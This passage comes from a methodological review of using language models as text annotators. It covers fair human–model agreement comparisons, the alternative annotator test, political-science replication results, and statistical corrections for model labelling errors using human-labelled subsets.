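| A perfect model and the majority of three | 90% |

Adding annotators raises the model's score further. The majority vote of five such annotators is right 94% of the time, and the same model would agree with it 77% of the time. Measuring agreement with kappa doesn't remove the problem. If the two categories are equally common, kappa is 0.36 between two annotators but 0.48 between the model and the majority vote of three.

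In this example, the model's score of 74% is lower than its true accuracy of 80%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on a model's true accuracy. By the earlier formula for shared errors, the score is a lower bound with two categories as long as the model repeats no more than half of the wrong reference labels.

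### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison treats the model as one more annotator. The researcher can measure how often the model matches individual annotators and how often those annotators match each other on the same texts. In the example, both rates are 68% if the model is as accurate as a person, and the model's rate is higher only if the model is more accurate. The researcher can also recruit a fourth annotator and compare both that person and the model with the majority of the first three. If both are as accurate as the first three annotators, each would match the majority on 74% of the texts.

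Comparing a model's match with the majority label to the agreement between pairs of annotators favours the model, here by six points. Comparing it to each annotator's match with the majority favours the annotators, because the majority includes that annotator's own vote. All three annotators agree on 52% of the texts, and two of the three form the majority on the other 48%, so an annotator matches the majority 0.52 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 84% of the time on average. A model as accurate as the annotators would appear ten points worse.

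### Leaving one annotator out

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* builds a decision rule on a fair comparison of this kind. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed it to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a researcher may use a model in place of another annotator. Ordinary scores can't settle this, since there is no general standard for whether an F1 of 0.6, for example, is enough. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. For categories, it works as follows:

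1. Leave out one annotator, A.
2. For each text that A labelled, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose A's label and the share who chose the model's label.
3. Give the model credit for the text if its share is at least as high as A's, and give A credit if A's share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get credit.
4. Calculate the percentage of texts for which each got credit, and subtract an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from A's percentage because people cost more than models.
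5. Test whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than A's reduced percentage. If it is, the model wins against A.
6. Do the same for every other annotator, with a correction for running several related tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the model wins, and the model passes if this is at least half.

For the significance test, let $d_i$ be 1 for a text where only A gets credit, −1 where only the model does, and 0 for a tie. With $n$ texts, an average of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s$,

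$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

and the model wins if $t$ is far enough below zero.

Suppose A and the model tie on 78 of 100 texts, A is closer to the others on 12, and the model is closer on 10. Then $\bar{d}$ is 0.02 and $s$ is about 0.47. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts. If A is an expert, $t$ is (0.02 − 0.20)/0.047 = −3.8, and the model wins easily, even though A was closer to the other annotators more often. Without the allowance, $t$ would be 0.4 and the model would not win. A model that passes the test may therefore still be somewhat worse than most of the annotators, but not by more than the allowance.

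When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, nearly every model passed on every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. They advise researchers to justify the value they choose, for example by the cost of the annotators and the harm that mistakes would do. Their defaults give models the largest allowance against experts, which is awkward because experts' labels are often the ones researchers least want to lose.

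### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two models couldn't process images, so the results for the two image tasks cover only four. The table gives the results for zero-shot prompts.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
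| CEBaB-A | Sentiment towards four aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| WAX | Relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support in chatbots' answers to queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
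| KiloGram | Free descriptions of tangram pictures | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench | Comparing two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

The models passed 25 of the 56 tests. On the three datasets with expert annotators, they passed only 2 of 18, despite the larger allowance. Different tasks may explain some of the lower pass rate, because the experts judged conversations and summaries while many of the crowd workers judged restaurant reviews. With four labelled examples in the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval.

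Success also varied within datasets. On skin lesions, every model passed for features of colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, every model passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the other nine qualities. A researcher who measures several things therefore needs a separate test for each.

SummEval also shows how a model can do well for a poor reason. Mistral 7B had the highest average percentage of credited texts, although its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12. Its advantage came from ratings of consistency. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral gave it nearly as often, while the other models gave it about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the texts to correct for such imbalance.

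A more basic limit is that the model is judged only against the other annotators, so a model that copied every mistake of the majority would score perfectly. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets credit for every text. If the left-out annotator chose the majority label, the model and the annotator tie. If not, leaving the annotator out takes a vote from that annotator's label and none from the majority's, so the model stays ahead.

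The test is also easier to pass when the human annotators label poorly, so a researcher could cheat by recruiting careless ones. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human–human agreement alongside the test result and to use a smaller allowance when that agreement is low.

### Newer models and changing groups of annotators

The alternative annotator test requires people who have each labelled a fair number of the same texts, ideally at least 30. Crowd workers often label only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, a successor published in November 2026, remove this requirement by comparing groups of labels instead of individual people. A program draws a random sample of the texts and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. If $\alpha_h$ is the alpha of the human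 labels and $\alpha_m$ is the alpha after the replacement, the program calculates

$$\alpha_m - \alpha_h + 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_h)$$

and repeats this for 300 samples. The model passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of them. The last term is the allowance. When the human alpha is 0.60, replacing one label may lower it by up to 0.04, and when the human alpha is 0.90, by up to 0.01.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models include GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but no Claude models or models from the GPT-6 generation. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%), but this figure is somewhat too high because the best prompt was chosen by its results on the same data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best,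 passing on 16 of its 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while the two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on 8 and 9 of 17. These rates are not comparable with the 25 of 56 above, because the tests and most of the datasets differ.

The task still mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant sentiment, where replacing a human label with a model's raised alpha from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. On the Loneliness dataset, the three human labels had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61. No model passed on Loneliness or on three other datasets.

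One of the image datasets came with separate reference labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. A typical human annotator was 94% accurate against those labels. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least that accurate, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test picks out accurate annotators, although labeling simple pictures of animals and vehicles leaves less room for interpretation than judging hostility does.

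A pass means little when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows as their agreement falls. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall but match a minority of annotators poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were included. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators, and only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in every group.

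### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison for social scientists. They took 13 studies from three leading political science journals and added a study of climate security, a concept they expected to be hard for models. From each study they chose one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts at random. The three of them, all doctoral students in the field, each labelled every text without discussing it with the others. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

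The comparison is fair in the sense described above because it compares model-person pairs with pairs of people. The table shows the students' alphas alongside the models' alphas given earlier for the same two groups of tasks.

| | Students with each other | Models with students, without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

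On the first group, the best models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, while the weakest models agreed with them clearly less. On the second group, all 12 models matched or exceeded the agreement among humans, so human agreement is not an upper limit for models.

The students' alpha varied widely by task. It was 0.87 for attacks on opponents and −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive language in parliamentary speeches. A low alpha didn't always mean that a task was hard; it could also mean that the category was rare. On three of the seven tasks in the lower group, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the students agreed on the label for at least 85% of the texts.

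#### Do people and models struggle with the same texts?

Nakamura and colleagues set aside each of the three students in turn, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and checked how often each model matched the student set aside. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched that student on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they disagreed. On the other tasks, the rates were 81% and 65%.

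Setting one student aside makes it possible to test whether the students' errors were random. If they were, a disagreement between the other two would give no information about the third, and the models would match the third equally often on both kinds of text. The drop in matches is therefore evidence that some texts are harder for everyone.

The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that split the students. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0.14 when one of 13 models dissents and 0.26 when two do. On the tasks with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. On the other tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

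Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this shared disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or codebooks. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if a text had one right answer that many readers missed.

#### A clearer codebook

Changing the codebook gives more direct evidence. In one task, students labelled whether records of American officials' advice during Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. Their alpha was only about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then wrote a codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose to 0.64.

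Some of that rise may come from the procedure. The students had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts once, so they may have shared an understanding that the rules didn't state. But this can't explain why most of the recent models, which had only the written rules, also agreed better with the students under the new codebook, several of them with an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on only one task, so nobody knows how much revising a typical codebook would improve agreement.

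#### How strong was the human side?

The students had no training on the tasks, no pilot round and no discussion of hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues chose this so that the students would have no information the models lacked, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Their results therefore compare models with attentive but untrained people. Each task had 100 texts, so the figures for individual tasks are also rough.

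Few of the original studies had published their codebooks, so Nakamura and colleagues rebuilt them from the articles with help from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models they tested. To check whether this mattered, they ran three further tasks with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. Two included labels from several of the original coders, which allows a comparison with people who had no part in the new study.

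| Task | Original coders with each other | GPT-5.5 with original coders | Another strong model with original coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-category task | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Nostalgia in party politics | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 (Gemma 3 27B) |

The third task used the codebook on political violence in Pakistan, with 12 categories and one original label per text. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those labels at 0.64 and 0.67, while the three students agreed at 0.46. The models may have applied the long codebook more thoroughly than the students did. They may also have seen the original labels in training, because the dataset predates them.

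Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five specialists with doctorates for two of the tasks. The specialists labelled 20 texts per task, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. Where the models agreed most, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the models 90% of the time. Where the models agreed least, these figures fell to 60% and 56%, not far above coin-tossing. The specialists' knowledge evidently didn't settle how to label these texts, though the sample is tiny.

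### Models against crowd workers and students

The 165 crowd workers in the same study agreed with the students less often than the models did. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one task, half of them easy for the models and half hard. On the two tasks with specialists, crowd workers matched the specialists on 68% of the easy texts, while the models matched them on 90%. On the hard texts, crowd workers matched the specialists 66% of the time and the models 56%, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked the hard texts because the models disagreed about them, which put the models at a disadvantage.

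This fits the result that first drew attention to the subject. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers. The comparison was fair because the reference labels came from neither the model nor the crowd workers, but crowd workers are the cheapest kind of human labour.

Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, set a harder task, using 210 full-length Spanish news articles about a programme to pay off municipal debts. Experts first discussed the articles and agreed on reference labels for five questions, such as which municipalities an article mentions, whether it criticises a municipality's performance and who makes the criticism. The questions can require local knowledge, such as the difference between Barcelona's city government and the provincial administration.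 Students at a Spanish university answered the same questions for pay that depended on their performance. Four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also answered them, with zero-shot prompts.

Bermejo and colleagues found that the models came closer to the experts than the students did on every measure, and that the newest models did best. The models still outperformed the students when the researchers counted only the better half of the students. The models also did better on long, difficult articles than the students did on short, easy ones.

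Fatigue or lack of interest may explain part of the students' result, but a researcher who hires students will face the same problems. The study is less useful to someone who could hire experts. Because the experts settled on their labels together, it can't show whether a model agrees with an expert as closely as a second expert would.

Comparisons between models and experts are easier to interpret when the right answer is on record. Bermejo and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Törnberg in which GPT-4 guessed politicians' parties from single tweets in 11 countries. The model was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the majority vote of expert coders. Human agreement can't limit a model's score on this task, because the reference labels don't come from annotators. The tweets were public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training, but few would have carried a party label.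 Guessing a party is also a different skill from applying a codebook.

### Two results from 2026

Researchers now often check a model's labels against human–human agreement as part of studies on other topics. Two such checks from 2026 had different outcomes.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users tell them they are wrong. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, label 32,340 responses in four ways, including whether the chatbot kept its original claim and what support it gave. One expert labelled 320 of the responses, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels.

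| Label | Model and first expert (kappa) | Two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Where the chatbot placed authority | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| How it treated the user | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What support it gave | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| All four | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Overall, the model agreed with the first expert more closely than the second expert did. The comparison is nearly fair, but the two columns are based on different numbers of responses, and the model was compared only with the first expert. If the second expert was less careful than the first, the agreement between experts in the right-hand column would be too low a standard for the model.

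The two kappas in the first row are similar, but a closer check by Alnasser and colleagues suggests that the model didn't apply this label as the experts did. The label records whether a chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. The model matched the first expert on 70.9% of the full sample, but where both experts chose the same answer, it matched them only 44.9% of the time. If hard cases explained its mismatches, it should have done better where the experts agreed. On the simpler question of whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim, the model matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time. It therefore probably drew the finer boundaries in a different place from both experts, which the two kappas couldn't show.

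In the other study, a model did not meet this standard. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) examined how 162 people worked with a chatbot after reading an accurate or misleading description of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the participants' messages as directive or collaborative. A directive message only tells the chatbot to act, as in "Try again", while a collaborative one builds on the chatbot's last answer, as in "I liked the animal theme, keep that but make it funnier". The model labelled each message three times, and the majority label counted.

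The model's agreement with human annotators was "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, one step below the "moderate" agreement among the annotators themselves. Even the annotators' agreement was too low to suggest an easy task. Morabito and colleagues chose a small, cheap model because the job took nearly 10,000 calls, so a stronger model might have done better.

In the same study, the researchers used GPT-5 to score the quality of participants' writing, such as job application messages and funny acronyms. Its scores correlated with human ratings about as well as human raters' scores did with each other. A check on one of these tasks would have been a poor guide to the other, even with the same participants and researchers.

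## From agreement on labels to correct research conclusions

Researchers usually want labels in order to compute a downstream estimate from them, such as the share of tweets that are hostile or the difference between two parties' shares. A model can agree with people as well as people agree with each other and still produce a wrong estimate, because the estimate depends on which texts the model mislabels as well as how many.

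### Errors that go with the variable under study

Suppose parties A and B each post 1,000 tweets, 200 of them hostile. A model labels nearly all the tweets correctly, but it labels 40 harmless tweets by party A as hostile, because that party's politicians swear when they joke, and it misses 40 hostile tweets by party B, because that party's politicians insult people politely.

| | Party A | Party B | Both |
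|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tweets | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Tweets the model labels hostile | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Wrong labels | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The model's accuracy is 96%, its F1 is 0.90, and its overall share of hostile tweets is exactly right. Yet the researcher will report that 24% of party A's tweets are hostile and only 16% of party B's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 samples, so the false result looks very secure, and collecting more tweets would make it look even more so. If the same 80 errors had consisted of 20 false alarms and 20 misses in each party, the researcher would have reported 20% for both.

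Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, state the condition for using model labels without correction. They define the error on a text as the model's label minus the label that the researcher would assign after reading the text carefully. If the labels are the outcome in a linear regression, the coefficient from the model's labels is

$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the coefficient that correct labels would give, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient from a regression of the errors on the same explanatory variables. In the example, the average error is +0.04 for party A and −0.04 for party B, so $\lambda$ is 0.08, and the errors account for the whole reported gap. The model's labels give the correct coefficient in this regression only if $\lambda$ is zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the same result for simulated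 survey respondents, where errors that average zero overall still shift the comparison between two political groups.

High accuracy limits how much labeling errors can bias an estimate. In a comparison of two equally large groups, a model with 95% accuracy can bias the difference by at most ten percentage points, although Camuffo and colleagues write that the bias can be arbitrarily large. Ten points is still too much for a researcher who is looking for a difference of three.

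Errors can also shrink a real difference when the model has the same error rates for both parties. Suppose 30% of party A's tweets and 20% of party B's are hostile, and for each party the model catches 80% of hostile tweets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It will label 31% of A's tweets and 24% of B's as hostile, a gap of seven points instead of ten. Fang and colleagues describe this as the usual effect of random error, which weakens associations, whereas systematic error pushes an estimate in a particular direction.

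The bias is harder to predict if the labels are the explanatory variable, as in a study of whether hostile tweets get more replies. False alarms put harmless tweets in the hostile group, which tends to shrink the difference between the groups. But if the false alarms are mostly jokes, and jokes get many replies, the difference may grow. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a researcher can ignore such problems in every possible study only if the model makes no errors.

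They also show how much estimates can vary. They took headlines from 2019 about 6,000 listed stocks and had five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, label each headline as good, bad or neutral news for the company. They gave each model nine prompts and related the labels to each stock's later returns. Depending on the model and prompt, the coefficients differed in size, statistical significance and even sign. The headlines and returns were the same each time, so the differences came from the labels, but without human labels nobody could tell which estimate to believe.

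The direction of the bias can also differ between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes some models that are too lenient, which makes an online community look safer than it is. Others choose "neutral" too often, which makes public opinion look less polarised than it is. A researcher who changes models halfway through a project could therefore reverse the finding without changing the analysis.

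### How often do model labels change a conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tried to measure this risk. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour manifestos.

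For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the model's labels. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if it disagreed with the conclusion from the human labels on whether the groups differed significantly, at the 5% level, or on which group had the higher share.

The best models gave a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest ones for about 50%. Random labels would have given a wrong conclusion for about 53%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o, which had the lowest risk of a wrong conclusion, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

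The latest version of the study, from October 2025, covers Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and would probably do better, but it is hard to guess by how much, because the gains from larger models were already shrinking. For Llama models, moving from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk by almost 14 percentage points, but going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by only 5.

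Some of the wrong conclusions are also less serious than they sound. If a result based on human labels falls just inside the 5% significance threshold, changing a few labels can move it just outside. Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a false positive came close to 70% for results near that threshold. But errors remained common far from it, and even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

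#### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find which features of a study were associated with wrong conclusions. The most important was whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, which accounted for 57% of the variation the regression explained. The task accounted for 21%, and the model's F1 for 8%. The choice between zero-shot and few-shot prompts accounted for 0.1%, and the choice between brief and detailed prompts for 0.01%.

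These shares are easy to misread because the regression explained only 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions. Also, when a better prompt raises F1, part of its benefit counts as model performance. Higher F1 generally went with lower risk, but on one task about essays, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time.

Human–human agreement on a task did not predict the risk of wrong conclusions either. This finding calls for caution because Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, to get clean reference labels. Krippendorff's alpha was therefore exactly 1 for most of the tasks where they could calculate it and below 1 for only five, which is too little variation to show whether agreement matters in general. The results do show that conclusions can often be wrong even on texts that people labelled unanimously. Passing the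 alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

The study also shows how easily someone could abuse the choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for about 70% of them. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried.

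#### One hundred human labels on their own

Baumann and colleagues also tested discarding the model's labels and analysing a small random sample of human labels instead. With 100 human labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when researchers used model labels alone or simply mixed them with the human labels.

However, small samples can easily have a low rate of false positives, because they seldom show any significant difference. Random labels had an even lower rate, 8%. If the true shares in two groups are 30% and 20%, and a researcher labels 50 texts from each, the test will detect the difference only about one time in five.

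The result for 1,000 human labels is more impressive because the error rate also includes missed differences. These labels alone led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, less often on average than any method that included model labels. But many studies can't afford 1,000 careful labels, and a study that compares dozens of small groups would need far more.

### Correcting the estimate with a random subset

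Researchers can also use the human labels to estimate the model's error and subtract it. Suppose a model labels 18% of the tweets in a large collection as positive. People label a random subset, in which the model finds 17% positive and they find 11%. The model's figure is six points too high in the subset, so the corrected figure for the collection is

$$18\% - (17\% - 11\%) = 12\%$$

This works because the subset is random, so the model's average error there is an unbiased estimate of its average error in the whole collection. The estimate is unbiased whatever causes the errors, even if they are correlated with the speaker's party.

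Two widely used versions of this idea date from 2023 and are called prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe both as ways of correcting predictions with a smaller set of trusted labels. In a simple form, the correction replaces each label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

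where $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label for text $i$ (1 for positive, 0 for anything else) and $Y_i$ is the human label. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text would be chosen for the subset. Texts outside the subset simply keep the model's label.

Suppose the collection holds 100,000 tweets and people label 500 of them, so $\pi_i$ is 0.005 and each labeled tweet represents 200. If the model labels one of these positive and a person does not, its corrected value is 1 + 200 × (0 − 1) = −199. This value is meaningless as a label for one tweet, but it removes the 200 false positives that the tweet represents. All the corrected values together average 12%.

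The same values can replace the labels in a regression. For a linear regression with the label as the outcome, Ludwig and colleagues give an equivalent method. The researcher regresses the model's labels on party in the large collection, regresses the model's errors on party in the subset, and subtracts the second coefficient from the first. In the earlier example, this would remove the false eight-point gap, apart from chance error in the subset.

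Some texts can have a higher chance of selection than others, as in an enriched sample, but the researcher must know each text's chance, and none can be zero. A researcher who hand-labels only the texts where the model's confidence seems low can't use the method, because that subset contains no information about errors the model makes with high confidence.

In design-based supervised learning, the researcher usually trains another program on the hand-labelled texts before applying the correction. This program predicts the human label from the model's label and other variables, such as party or the labels of other models. Each text's prediction comes from a version trained without that text, so that the program can't simply repeat a label it has memorised. The formula then corrects these predictions instead of the raw model labels. Fang and colleagues point to software packages for both methods.

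### The price in precision

The corrected figure of 12% is less precise than one might expect from 100,000 tweets, because it depends on the 500 that people labelled. Suppose 45 of these were labelled positive by both the model and the annotators, 40 by the model alone, and 10 by the annotators alone. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is then about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 15%. An analysis that treated the model's labels as correct would give an interval of 17.8% to 18.2%, which is much narrower but centred on the wrong value.

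In this example, the correction is no more precise than the 500 human labels alone, which give 11% with the same standard error of 1.4 points. In a large collection, this correction is more precise than human labels alone only if the model's errors vary less than the labels themselves:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{Y} - Y) < \text{Var}(Y)$$

If the model had made only 5 false alarms and 5 misses in the subset, the standard error would have been 0.6 points. A researcher would need about 2,400 human labels to get the same precision without the model. But for a category with 2% prevalence, a model with 98% accuracy adds almost no precision, because its errors are about as common as positive texts.

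A researcher can do better by giving a weak model less weight. With half weight, the estimate in the example is

$$11\% + 0.5 \times (18\% - 17\%) = 11.5\%$$

and the standard error falls to about 1.1 points. Confidence-driven inference, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, learns such a weight from the data. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that precision also depends on whether the researcher keeps the model's probabilities. A tweet that is positive with a probability of 0.55 and one with a probability of 0.99 both become "positive" if the researcher keeps only the most likely label.

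Studies disagree about how much the correction helps in practice. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 descriptions of bills from the United States Congress and used the human topic labels for only 250 descriptions in each sample. The corrected estimates had a smaller average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone for every combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. The 95% confidence intervals for the corrected estimates also contained the right value about 95% of the time.

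In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections brought false positives down to or near the intended level, but their rate of missing real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of simply mixing human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone balanced the two kinds of error better.

Ludwig and colleagues measured the precision of estimates, while Baumann and colleagues counted missed differences. An estimate can become more precise and still fall short of statistical significance, in which case the difference is still missed. The topic of a bill may also be easier to label than many of the 37 tasks, and some of those tasks had fewer than 2,000 texts. If people have already labelled 1,000 of them, the model's labels add little. The correction is most useful when the collection is large, the model is fairly accurate and the budget for human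 labels is small.

Whether or not correction improves precision, it also leaves a researcher with much less to gain from trying prompts until one produces the desired result, because every model and prompt then gives an estimate of the same quantity.

### Biased human labels

The correction moves the estimate towards what the annotators would have found if they had labelled everything, so any bias in their labels also biases the result. Suppose that 14% of the tweets in the subset are really positive, but the annotators missed some dry humour and found only 11%. The researcher then reports a corrected figure of 12% when it should have been 15%.

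Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested how serious this can be. They used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks, and asked whether logged-in editors attacked others less often. They treated labels from a separate panel of crowd workers as the truth. By those labels, the odds of containing an attack were about a quarter as high for comments by logged-in editors as for other comments (a regression coefficient of −1.42). They used a simple classifier based on word frequencies instead of a language model.

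| Labels used | Average bias in the coefficient | Runs in which the 95% interval contained the target |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0% |
| Correction with ordinary human labels | 0.33 | 0% |
| Correction with adjudicated labels only | 0.005 | 93.5% |
| Two-stage correction | 0.009 | 97.5% |

Correcting the classifier with ordinary human labels removed only a small part of the bias. A majority vote among annotators didn't solve the problem, because it can't remove mistakes they share. In the easiest of Chew and Williams's simulations, the corrected share of positive texts was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the regression coefficient, which should have been 1, was at least 0.4 too low. A researcher who checked only the overall share would have missed the error in the coefficient.

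The two-stage correction in the last row is Chew and Williams's remedy. Annotators label a random subset, and an adjudicator then settles the labels for a random part of it. In the tweet example, suppose the annotators found 10% positive in the adjudicated part and the adjudicator found 13%. Adding this 3-point difference raises the annotators' figure for the whole subset from 11% to 14%. The model found 17% positive in the same subset, so its overall figure of 18% becomes 18 − (17 − 14) = 15%. In the Wikipedia test, the two-stage correction reduced the typical error by about 15% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, because the annotators' labels still contained useful information.

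The adjudicator can review a larger share of the texts on which the annotators disagreed, but must also review some on which they agreed, in case they made the same mistake. A biased adjudicator will also bias the result.

Egami and Shin propose a method that needs no trusted human labels. It uses labels from at least three models and estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, much as Dawid and Skene did for anaesthetists. It assumes that the models' errors are related only through features the researcher has measured, such as a text's length, style or subject. If all the models misread the same kind of joke and the measured features don't identify it, the estimate will be biased. With more than three models, a researcher can partly test this assumption. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for models with overlapping training data and recommend collecting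 a small set of human labels instead.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

All these corrections assume that each text has one correct label. For texts with more than one defensible label, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts, of which 300 are clearly positive, 550 are clearly negative and 150 are ambiguous. The positive share is 30% if every ambiguous text counts as negative and 45% if every one counts as positive. Any way of labelling the ambiguous texts gives a share in that range.

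In general, let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. With $N$ texts, the positive share lies between

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1 - A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[(1 - A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i + A_i\right]$$

The distance between the bounds equals the share of ambiguous texts. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink as the collection grows, because we can't determine which reading of an ambiguous text is right by adding more texts.

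A collection of 100,000 texts is too large for people to check each one for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models as a first guess. In their replications of political science studies, models disagreed more on texts that people also disagreed about. The researcher has several models label every text and provisionally counts a text as ambiguous if the models disagree on it. People then judge a random subset, and the researcher uses their judgments to correct the first guess as before. If models disagree on 12% of the collection, and in the subset they disagree on 10% while people judge 13% to be ambiguous, the corrected share is 12 − (10 − 13) = 15%.

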